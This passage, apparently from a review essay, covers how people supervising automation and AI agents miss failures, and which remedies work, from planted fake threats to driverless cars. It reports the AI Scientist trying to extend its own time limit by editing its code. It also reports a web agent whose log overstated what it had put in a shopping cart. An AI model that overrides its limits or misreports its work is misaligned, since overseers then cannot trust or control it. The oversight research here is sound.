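In the 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors working without AI found fewer adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after they had got used to working with it. If the AI caused the drop, it also affects supervision, because doctors who have become worse at finding growths on their own will miss more of those the AI fails to mark, even when they are paying full attention. But a change in patients or workload could also have caused it. Both medical studies involved AI that reads images, not a language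 model.

### Checking the work of an agent

An AI agent gives people more to check than a single answer, because it may visit dozens of web pages and make a small decision on each. A mistake in any of these decisions can spoil the result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of how people look for such mistakes. In each, 12 employees of a large technology firm checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser for its user and lists its steps as it goes.

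In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Another was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and eight of nine attempts succeeded. In the one failure, the user had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the user believed it, though the agent had added only two. As on the *Royal Majesty*, the person checked the machine's work against the machine's own record of it.

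In the second study, people reviewed finished tasks and judged whether the result was correct. When the result was wrong, people who saw the agent's work as a flowchart recognised this 39 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for people who saw a list of the task's requirements with evidence for each. The researchers had not spread the tasks evenly across the displays, so part of that difference may come from the tasks. The explanations people gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, or that they would have done it in a similar way. But an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a mistake, such as reading the wrong line of a price list.

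The third study, which used GPT-5, tested a new display built around the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who spotted a wrong result did so 0.65 standard deviations faster with the new display than with the old one, but overall accuracy hardly changed. People who missed a mistake were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in their answer with the new display. These estimates are rough because the study had 12 participants. But a tool that makes checking feel more thorough without making it more accurate could do harm, since a confident reviewer has little reason to look again.

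Two-thirds of the results in the second study and half of those in the third were wrong, yet people missed many of the errors. They had not seen a long run of correct results that could have made them less careful, so they probably missed the errors for other reasons, such as the amount of material to read and the plausibility of the agent's account.

Programmers who supervise coding agents use similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Tests are a reasonable first check, but they catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for, so the defects left for the developer are likely to be the hardest to see.

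The same paper describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep getting requests for permission stop reading them closely. A company that runs an agent can log how often its users approve actions and how this changes as they gain experience, but the logs don't show why it changes. A developer who reads every request in her first week and almost none by her tenth may have learned which actions are safe, or she may have stopped caring. To measure a miss rate, someone would have to check the approved actions for mistakes or plant some on purpose.

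Even a careful check of a result may not reveal how an AI agent produced it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test of the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. A scientist who looked only at the finished result could easily miss this.

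Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. Their evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Fieldwork is a good way to learn what kinds of failure occur and what people need to find them, but Passi and Singh did not compare supervisors of more and less reliable agents. Their claim about reliability is therefore a plausible extension of the older research, not a new finding.

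### How far accuracy explains the misses

People probably put less effort into checking AI output when the AI is more accurate. The recruiters and the fact-checkers both spent about 40 percent less time when they had reason to think the AI was right, although their tasks were very different and one of the AI systems predated the era of language models. But the experiments agree only about time, and neither provides a trustworthy miss rate at two levels of accuracy.

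The evidence for other causes is more direct. Jain and colleagues made people miss more of the AI's mistakes by changing only the presentation, and most of the mistakes in the study by Xu and colleagues were too hard for participants to catch. Such misses would continue even if the AI became less accurate, and they probably make up most of the misses in experiments that last an hour or two. Accuracy could matter more in everyday work, where people have months to get used to a system that rarely fails.

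Comparing old and new AI models in use would not separate these causes. A newer model is usually more accurate, but it also writes more fluently, and people give it longer and harder tasks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reviews research that found some users take a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer is correct. The newer model's remaining mistakes may also be subtler than the ones the upgrade removed. Any of these changes could raise the miss rate after an upgrade.

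An experimenter could avoid this problem by planting the same mistakes in every version. Suppose each reviewer checks 200 AI answers of the same style and length. One group's set includes 100 wrong answers, and the other's includes only 20 of those 100. The experimenter compares how many of the shared 20 each group misses. If the second group misses more, the difference must come from how often the AI was wrong, since those 20 answers are otherwise identical. Total harm would be higher in the second group only if its overall miss rate were more than five times the first group's.

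## Designs that try to keep the supervisor attentive

Planting mistakes in a machine's output is a way to measure supervision and might also improve it. Supervisors relax because they rarely see failures. Adding harmless fake failures makes them see failures more often without making the machine less reliable.

The alert supervisor from the earlier example missed 91 percent of failures when the machine was 99 percent reliable, so 9 failures got through per 1,000 occasions. Adding 90 fake failures per 1,000 occasions would make the same machine look 90 percent reliable to her. Her miss rate would fall to 39 percent and only about 4 real failures would get through, but she would also have to deal with the fake ones.

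### Fake weapons in baggage X-rays

Many airports try to keep screeners attentive with a system called threat image projection, which copies a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately tells her whether the threat was fake. If it was, she looks at the bag again with the fake removed. According to Caruso and colleagues, real targets turn up in well under 1 percent of baggage checks, so the fakes make threats seem far more common than they are.

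*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of records from a European airport, where 728 screeners saw about 1.2 million fake threat images, in 2.9 percent of bags. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of 1,184 such tests. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher at finding fakes had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding the real item.

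The fakes therefore measure a skill that matters. But every screener saw them, so these records can't show whether fakes make people better at finding real weapons. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection at airports that had adopted the system than at those that had not. They also cite screeners who said it made the job more engaging. The comparison between airports is more direct evidence of whether the fakes improve detection, although the airports may have differed in other ways. The finding is hard to check because the performance data are mostly secret.

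Controlled experiments give clearer evidence of a benefit. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 81 students looked for two letters, T and O, each of which appeared in 10 percent of displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained one of the letters raised the share of targets the students found in the original displays from 68.7 to 74.4 percent. The extra targets helped even when the students got no feedback on whether they had found them.

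But the benefit was narrow. One letter appeared in 80 percent of the extra displays, and detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent, while detection of the other rose only from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could be chance. In another experiment, some students saw only one of the letters in the extra displays, and they got no better at finding the other. If reviewing AI output works the same way, planting arithmetic mistakes would make reviewers better at catching arithmetic mistakes but might not help them notice an invented source.

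A fake target probably doesn't have to match the real one exactly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people found a rare tool more often if another kind of tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44 percent of images did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1 percent.

### More hits or more false alarms

People who expect more targets may simply report more of them, including some that aren't there. Wolfe and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated bags, 2 percent of which held a weapon. They inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, half with weapons, and told people after each bag in a burst whether they had been right. People then missed weapons no more often when weapons were rare than when they were common, but they also raised more false alarms. Their ability to tell weapons from harmless objects had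 not improved. Two later studies, one with professional baggage screeners and one with people who check for cervical cancer, found that bursts also improved this ability.

Wolfe and colleagues also tried making people respond more slowly and having two people search together, but neither raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested double reading, where two people examine each scan, against single reading plus extra images that always contained a target. The scans were simulated, and 4 percent contained targets. Single readers viewed the extra images in the time saved by not having a second reader, which raised the overall share of images with targets to 44 percent. With the more realistic images, the extra targets led to more hits and more false alarms, but readers were about equally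 good at telling targets from other objects in both conditions. The researchers had hoped to go on to a clinical trial but decided not to recommend one.

Still, the single reader with planted targets did roughly as well as two readers without them. But each experiment had only 14 readers, so the comparison is imprecise. Reading with planted targets can also be slow. In the simpler of the two experiments, readers took 23 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds when they worked in pairs.

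### Whether people learn to spot the fakes

A screener who recognises fakes because they look artificial may get better at finding fakes without getting better at finding real weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 fakes from a European airport. They judged 34 percent to have a visible flaw or show an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Some bombs seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some weapons lay at an odd angle among flat items. These problems affected 65 percent of fakes placed among loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those placed in bags.

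To measure how much the flaws matter, the same research group had 83 other screeners search the same images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*). Weapons at odd angles were easier to find, but weapons that passed through other objects were not. The group estimated that without the odd angles, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8 percent of fakes instead of 11.7 percent. Visible flaws seem to inflate the scores only slightly.

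Repetition may be a bigger problem. Buser and colleagues studied an airport where scores rose over four years, but could not tell how much of the rise came from better skills and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport used two libraries, each showing about 250 objects from four angles, and replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. The average screener saw 345 fakes every six months. At that rate, a screener who worked there for all four years would have seen each object about four or five times.

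Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see only fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fake, so they want airports to keep running covert tests.

The planted errors that Yin and colleagues proposed would serve the same purpose for people who review AI output, but their effect on real reviewers is still unknown. Before anyone used the output, a company would have to remove any planted errors that the reviewer missed. It would also have to keep updating the errors it plants, because a new model may make different mistakes. Planting failures in a moving car would be much harder, because a fake failure that looks real to the driver may itself be dangerous.

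### Experiencing failures in training

Trainers can let people experience automation failures before they supervise the real system. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this on 23 engineering students with the simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid detected faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

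The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly before missing one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent also missed this fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced failures in training. The groups were small (the percentages imply eight people out of ten and two out of eleven), but so large a difference is unlikely to arise by chance.

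When the aid missed another fault a little later, the figures were 22 and 18 percent. The untrained students had apparently learned almost as much from one real failure as the others had from the training. The training is therefore most valuable where the first failure could be a disaster. But the students were tested on the same day they were trained, and a pilot or driver may go years without a failure. It isn't known whether the effect would last that long.

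At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it, with no real difference between the groups. The training had taught them to watch for faults that the aid failed to report, but not to distrust what it did report. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, by contrast, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more carefully, but did not check the system more when the aid reported nothing wrong. Trainers would therefore have to include each kind of failure they want people to catch, just as an airport needs fakes that resemble the real threats.

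A fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked up all the information they needed to reject it. More checking would not have helped them unless they also understood what they saw.

### Going back to manual work

Supervisors can also do the machine's job by hand from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 on a flight simulator. Partway through the experiment, they had some participants monitor the engines themselves for ten minutes, then switched the automation back on. Those participants went on to catch more of the automation's failures than people who had used it throughout.

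Having the supervisor do some of the work by hand is worthwhile only if the benefit outweighs the mistakes she makes while doing it. Suppose a machine fails once per 1,000 occasions, and an unaided person makes 20 harmful errors per 1,000. Even if the supervisor misses every failure, the machine causes only 1 harmful error per 1,000. Doing 5 percent of the work by hand would add about 1 more, roughly doubling the total. No improvement in her monitoring could make up for that, so she should practise in a simulator instead, though practice on the job could easily be worthwhile if the machine failed 50 times per 1,000.

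### Showing what the machine is doing

People recover badly from automation failures partly because they no longer make the decisions themselves and partly because they can't see what the machine is doing. If the first were the only reason, designers could help only by giving people back some of the work, which would lose some of the benefit of automation. If the second matters too, a better display could help people when the machine fails without making it less useful when it works. Wickens calls this possible gain a "free lunch".

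In experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati, 48 people with experience of air traffic control used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart, such as by telling one to climb. After working perfectly for several blocks of trials, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into the path of another. An ordinary radar display shows aircraft from above, which makes conflicts in altitude hard to see. Half the participants also had a side view that showed altitude.

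People's performance dropped sharply the first time the aid failed if they had no side view, but much less if they had one. With the side view, they also did slightly better while the aid worked and correctly answered more questions about the positions of the aircraft. The study tested how well people handled an unexpected failure, and its participants were more experienced than most laboratory volunteers.

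The side view showed the altitudes so that people could check the recommendation for themselves, but it did not explain the aid's reasoning. Wickens counts both as transparency, but they may have different effects. In the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, people became worse at catching the AI's mistakes when they were also shown its reasoning and verdict, but not when they were shown only search results and quotations. When a machine is wrong, its explanation can persuade people of the wrong answer. Designers should probably start by showing people the evidence, preferably from a source the machine doesn't control. But a second source helps only if someone looks at it. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* could have checked their position against Loran-C and didn't.

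### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to keep people from simply agreeing with an AI is to make them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Researchers call such designs "forcing functions", and Holstein and colleagues list them among several promising remedies that still have not eliminated overreliance.

In theory, if the supervisor always does the task herself before seeing the AI's answer, her effort no longer depends on how reliable the AI is. Her miss rate should then stay the same as the AI improves, and total harm should fall in proportion to the AI's failures. In practice, she may enter a careless guess because she knows the AI's answer is coming, and her effort then depends on the AI's reliability again.

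In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three designs meant to force people to think about an AI's advice. One made people decide before seeing the AI's answer, another made them wait for the answer, and the third showed the answer only if they asked. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they simply saw the AI's answer and an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so workers who have a choice may switch them off.

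Deciding before seeing the AI's answer can also take a lot of time. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment took about 20 seconds per application without an AI. If they had to decide first, they would still spend those 20 seconds, plus more on every application where the AI disagreed. They were wrong on 28 percent of applications, and the better AI was wrong on 15 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree with the AI on about 35 percent of applications, and both would be wrong on only 4 percent. The extra time might be worthwhile for a cancer scan, but an employer who bought the AI to save time would save none. The method also doesn't suit driving, where there is no separate answer to commit to.

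### Alerts and lockouts in cars

Car makers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring their eyes or hands and issuing alerts. Some cars can follow these alerts with a lockout like Autopilot's.

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports on 14 drivers who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. Alerts somewhat reduced hands-free driving in the short term. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 48 percent of the ten seconds before an ordinary alert and 35 percent of the ten seconds after it. But they let go more as the month went on. They had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of alerts in the first week and 43 percent in the fourth.

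The first alert was silent and appeared only on the central screen, so a driver looking at a phone could easily miss it. When alerts escalated, this silent phase lasted 13 seconds on average, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel about a quarter of a mile.

Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the last. One driver had 12 of the 16, so the drop mostly reflects how that person changed, though it could mean that lockouts work as a deterrent. In eight of the nine lockouts with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the alerts began. The sensor registered only turning force, so the system was partly locking drivers out for holding the wheel too still.

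Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learn a system's rules, so stricter rules could teach safer habits. That is plausible, but these drivers learned to meet the sensor's requirements. A camera's requirements are harder to meet without watching the road, though BlueCruise's camera counted glances of 0.2 seconds. Even perfect eye monitoring would not be enough, since 28 percent of the Volvo test-track drivers crashed although nearly all of them were looking at the obstacle.

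The IIHS rates the safeguards in Level 2 cars, and the European crash-test programme Euro NCAP grades how well assisted-driving systems keep the driver engaged. The IIHS gave nearly all of 14 car makers poor ratings for driver monitoring, according to Motor1's *IIHS: Drivers 'More Likely To Multitask' When Using Advanced Driving Assists*. Such ratings give manufacturers a reason to improve, but they score a system's design rather than its results. Researchers would have to compare cars with good and poor ratings to find out whether strict monitoring prevents crashes, and so far very few cars have good ratings.

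### Steering that stays on when the driver corrects it

Some Level 2 systems switch off their steering when the driver turns the wheel, which makes every small correction a nuisance. Others keep helping to steer while the driver adjusts the car's position in the lane. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports Alexandra Mueller's survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems shared the steering with the driver, while Tesla's and General Motors' did not.

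The owners watched videos from a driver's point of view and said what they would do. In one, a pickup with a trailer was driving on the edge of the next lane, and in another, it was weaving in and out of its lane. Owners of cars with shared steering were 40 percent less likely to say they would pass the steady pickup with no hands on the wheel, and 48 percent less likely to say so for the weaving pickup. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about where they would keep their hands.

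These are relative differences, so a 40 percent reduction could mean a drop from 50 to 30 percent of drivers or from 5 to 3 percent. Each group included one system that required hands on the wheel and one that allowed hands-free driving, which makes the comparison fairer. But people who buy a Ford or a Nissan may differ from people who buy a Tesla. Owners also may not act as they say they would, and the survey did not test whether they could catch a failure.

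Another argument for shared steering is that it works the way most drivers already expect. Most owners believed that their system kept helping when they steered, whether or not it did. A Tesla owner who nudges the wheel and lets go, expecting Autopilot to carry on, may briefly be in a car that nobody is steering.

### Which remedies have the best evidence

Planted failures have the strongest support, because several controlled experiments counted the targets people found, and airports have shown that the method is practical. Training with failures comes second because, although its effect was much larger, the evidence comes from 23 students on a single day. I would put displays of independent evidence third and a periodic return to manual work fourth, since both helped people deal with failures but have been tested little. Commit-first prompts come next, because they reduce overreliance but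 people dislike them. Alerts and lockouts rank lower, even though millions of cars have them, because the studies mostly measured where drivers looked and what they did with their hands, and the one study that staged a failure found many crashes despite the alerts. Shared steering comes last because only a survey supports it.

Hardly any of these tests used realistic failure rates. The aid in the training experiment missed two of 14 faults, the air traffic aid failed in one trial out of six, and each letter in Becker and colleagues' test appeared in a tenth of displays. The Tesla drivers faced the failure rate of a real car, but nobody counted the failures they missed.

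Airports could run a more realistic test by randomly assigning screeners to see different numbers of fakes and comparing their results in covert tests. If more fakes raised detection by 5.7 percentage points, as in Becker and colleagues' experiment, an airport would need roughly 1,750 covert tests to have a good chance of finding that effect. The airport Buser and colleagues studied would take about six years to run that many. Several airports would have to take part to get an answer sooner.

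## Designs that rely less on continuous supervision

Fake failures, alerts and better displays all leave the supervisor with the same job. Designers can also change the job so that nobody has to watch the machine continuously.

### Google's decision to remove the driver

Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a trial in the autumn of 2012 in which Google let employees from outside its self-driving project use its automated Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. Google told the volunteers that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay attention and knew a camera was filming them.

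The volunteers liked the cars, but within weeks some had stopped watching the road. One man turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop. Another employee fell asleep at about 55 mph, according to Business Insider. John Krafcik, who became chief executive in 2015, later said that a couple of days after that incident the company gave up on cars that needed human help. CleanTechnica (2017) reported that the company had been planning to sell a highway-only system but came to see it as too dangerous and too great a legal risk. Inattention was not the only reason for the change, because the company also wanted to carry people who can't drive.

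The trial had no comparison group, and Google did not publish how many failures the volunteers missed. But the trial does show how quickly people can relax, even when told that a system is unfinished.

Without a supervisor, nobody catches the machine's failures, so a driverless car is safer than a supervised one only if it fails much less often. If supervisors miss 28 percent of failures, as the Volvo drivers did on the test track, the driverless car has to fail less than 28 percent as often as the supervised one. If they are trained test drivers who miss only 3 percent, it has to fail less than 3 percent as often. These thresholds assume that failures are equally serious in both cars. A driverless car that stops safely when it can't handle a situation can fail more often and still be safer.

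### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77) and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

Waymo's researchers count its crashes from the reports that companies must send to the federal regulator, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. They also raise the human figure to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that drivers don't report to the police. Without that last adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent, compared with 82 percent with it.

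The human figure includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. The researchers can't adjust for time of day either. Quartz (2026) reported another objection, that the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The record is also too short for a precise comparison of deaths, because at the national rate for 2013, human drivers would have been involved in about three over that distance.

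The insurers' institute IIHS made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It counted only the crashes that its researchers thought an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

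The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 percent higher in Austin, but the sample there was small. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the two analyses count different crashes and cover different years, and Waymo's adjustment for dense areas may explain some of the gap. The IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

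Neither analysis compared driverless cars with supervised ones. The indirect evidence favours driverless cars, because Cicchino found that cars with partial automation crashed about as often as similar cars without it. But people use partial automation mostly on highways, and Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways.

Waymo has recently had the most trouble on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from them. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure near Burlingame and that a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard. They had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps that followed similar incidents in May. *Waymo says its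 robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, while its service on city streets continued.

An attentive person at the wheel would probably have recognised a closed lane. The incidents also illustrate a risk peculiar to driverless fleets. Every car runs much the same software and may make the same mistake, whereas human supervisors vary in what they miss. But engineers can correct the whole fleet at once, and a regulator can take it off the road.

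People still supervise driverless cars during development. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that the IIHS judged reportable, 25 happened while a person was supervising the automation. Waymo planned to keep testing with trained specialists during the freeway pause, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). Their job is much like that of Uber's operator in Tempe, and it gets more monotonous as the cars improve. A company can reduce the danger with short shifts, a second person in the car and regular review of video, but these measures would be hard to impose on millions of car owners.

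### Warning the driver before handing back

Conditional automation, or Level 3, lets the driver look away and is designed to warn her when she has to take over. She only has to respond to an alarm, which people do much better than detecting failures themselves. Even Uber's distracted operator had taken over promptly when an alert sounded earlier in her drive.

Researchers have studied this handover intensively. In a typical experiment, a person in a driving simulator reads or plays a game until an alert signals her to take over, and the experimenters measure how long she takes to steer or brake. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites one review of 129 experiments on takeover times and another of 189 studies on how to design the warning.

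The time drivers need to retake control varies widely. Waymo cites research at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to do so safely, and a federal study in which some took up to 17 seconds. Stanford researchers found that most people who were playing a game on a phone needed more than five seconds, according to Arkansas Online (2017). At 65 mph, a car travels about 480 feet in five seconds and 1,600 feet in 17.

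An average takeover time is therefore a poor guide for designers. Ten seconds' notice would be enough for most of the drivers in the Virginia Tech study but not for the slowest in the federal one, so the car needs a way to stop safely if nobody responds. It also has to either keep driving competently during those ten seconds or detect the problem far enough ahead, which at 65 mph means about 950 feet. At 25 mph the distance is about 370 feet, so slow traffic jams are the easiest place to start.

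A driver may also take the wheel quickly and still drive badly. If she has been reading, she may not know that a truck is beside her, and she has only seconds to find out.

Vehicles with Level 3 systems were still very rare in July 2026, according to the IIHS. Audi announced a Level 3 system for its A8 in 2017 but never activated it for customers, and Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022.

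The remaining danger is a failure the car doesn't detect, as in the two BlueCruise crashes. Those drivers were supposed to be watching the road, whereas Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away.

Suppose the car notices and announces a share d of its failures in time, and the driver handles a share c of those. If she catches none of the others because she is looking away, her overall miss rate is 1 − d·c. Conditional automation is then safer than supervision of an equally reliable car if

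d·c > 1 − m,

where m is the miss rate of a supervisor who is meant to watch continuously. With m at 28 percent, d·c must exceed 72 percent. If drivers handle 95 percent of warnings, the car has to announce about 76 percent of its failures in time. Against a supervisor who misses only 5 percent, even a car that announced every failure would do no better.

This requirement gets easier to meet as supervision gets worse. If a car is so reliable that its supervisor misses 90 percent of failures, warnings would be an improvement even if they led the supervisor to handle only 15 percent. But d may fall as well, because engineers can most easily fix the failures that the car itself detects, so those that remain in a mature system may be mostly silent. A manufacturer would have to measure d directly, for example by having test drivers record every dangerous situation that the car failed to announce.

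### Sending people only the uncertain cases

Selective referral applies a similar idea to work that can wait. An AI system decides the cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person, who has time to examine each one properly.

Jain and colleagues tested this with their fact-checking AI. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. They accepted its verdict on any sentence where more than 62 percent of the runs agreed and sent the other 280 to people. Several people judged each one, and the majority verdict counted.

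| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, majority verdict | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with uncertain sentences referred to people | 89.3% |
| The same, with search results and quotations for the people | 91.3% |

The reviewers had to check only the 15 percent of sentences that were referred to them. The AI was wrong on nearly 40 percent of these, about three times its overall error rate, so referral could counter the low-prevalence effect without making the AI less reliable.

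But the referred sentences were harder for people too. The human majority verdict was right on 71 percent of them, compared with 81 percent of the full set. A reviewer who gets only such cases has a more tiring job, and she no longer sees the easy cases that could remind her what a normal one looks like. Selective referral gives people, by design, the kind of leftover tasks that Bainbridge complained about.

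Referral cannot catch mistakes the AI makes confidently. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 111 of them in referred sentences. It was confident in the other 125, so no reviewer saw them. Even if reviewers had corrected every referred mistake, accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5 percent.

Even a well-calibrated AI makes some mistakes with high confidence. About one in 20 of the answers it gives with 95 percent confidence will be wrong, and it may give a great many such answers. Calibration can also fail when the work changes. An AI may approve a new kind of fraud with high confidence, and then nobody will review the case.

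A company can have people check a random sample of the confident decisions. In this experiment, a 5 percent sample would have contained about 82 sentences and six mistakes. That is enough for the company to notice if confident mistakes became much more common, but nearly all of the mistakes would go uncorrected. The people checking the sample would also see few errors, so their supervision would degrade too, though on a smaller scale.

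Agarwal and colleagues compared referral with having people check everything. From their first experiment with GPT-4o, they predicted that people who saw the AI's estimate for every statement would be right 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for the AI alone. They predicted that letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident and referring the rest to people would raise accuracy to 75.1 percent. A second experiment confirmed that referral did best, and the accuracy of every policy they tested was within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction.

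The gain came from keeping people away from cases where they would have overruled a correct AI. Showing reviewers the AI's estimate on the referred cases made little difference, because an estimate near 50 percent gives a person almost no information. When the AI's estimate for a statement was exactly 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time. That is a useful improvement over chance, but such cases become rarer as AI improves. This helps explain why the researchers expected people to add so little to GPT-5.6 Sol, although the best policy would still refer a substantial share of cases to human reviewers.

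Both gains may also be slightly larger than everyday use would produce. Jain and colleagues chose their cut-off from among those that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. Researchers in both studies checked the AI's confidence against known answers, which a company often won't have for new work.

The condition for conditional automation applies here too, with d as the share of its mistakes that the AI refers to a person. In the fact-checking experiment, d was only 47 percent, so referral could catch at most that share of the AI's mistakes. Someone who checked every sentence might catch more, but she would have seven times as much to read and would add a mistake whenever she overturned a correct verdict.

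The right cut-off depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a review costs $1 and catches half of all mistakes, and each missed mistake costs $1,000. Review is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds 0.2 percent. With a cut-off that low, the reviewer would receive nearly everything, including many correct answers, and would again be watching for rare failures. Selective referral therefore works best where an occasional confident mistake is tolerable.

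### Keeping the person in control

Designers can also reverse the roles, so that the person does the work and the machine steps in when she lapses. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 91 students in a desktop driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Each drove for under three minutes while doing a memory task on a laptop, and met two obstacles. Some supervised automation that drove straight at the obstacles, and some drove with no automation. The rest drove by hand with an eye tracker, and if they looked away for too long, the car took over the steering and slowed down, in some versions only when it also predicted a collision or a departure from the road. Supervisors failed to respond to 31 percent of obstacles, compared with 3 percent for drivers with the backup. The backup drivers were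 distracted 54 percent of the time, about the same as people with no automation and well below the supervisors' 75 percent. But the backup drivers hit the obstacles in 45 of 102 encounters, while people with no automation avoided all 24 of theirs. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 37 of those collisions to drivers who were trying to swerve but couldn't get control back, or to faults in the system. Better engineering might fix the faults, but any design that takes control from the driver risks a struggle over it. A backup makes driving safer only if it prevents more crashes than it causes, so it needs to recognise danger in time, seldom intervene by mistake, and yield at once when the driver responds. Automatic emergency braking comes close to this, because it only brakes, and only in the last moments before a crash.
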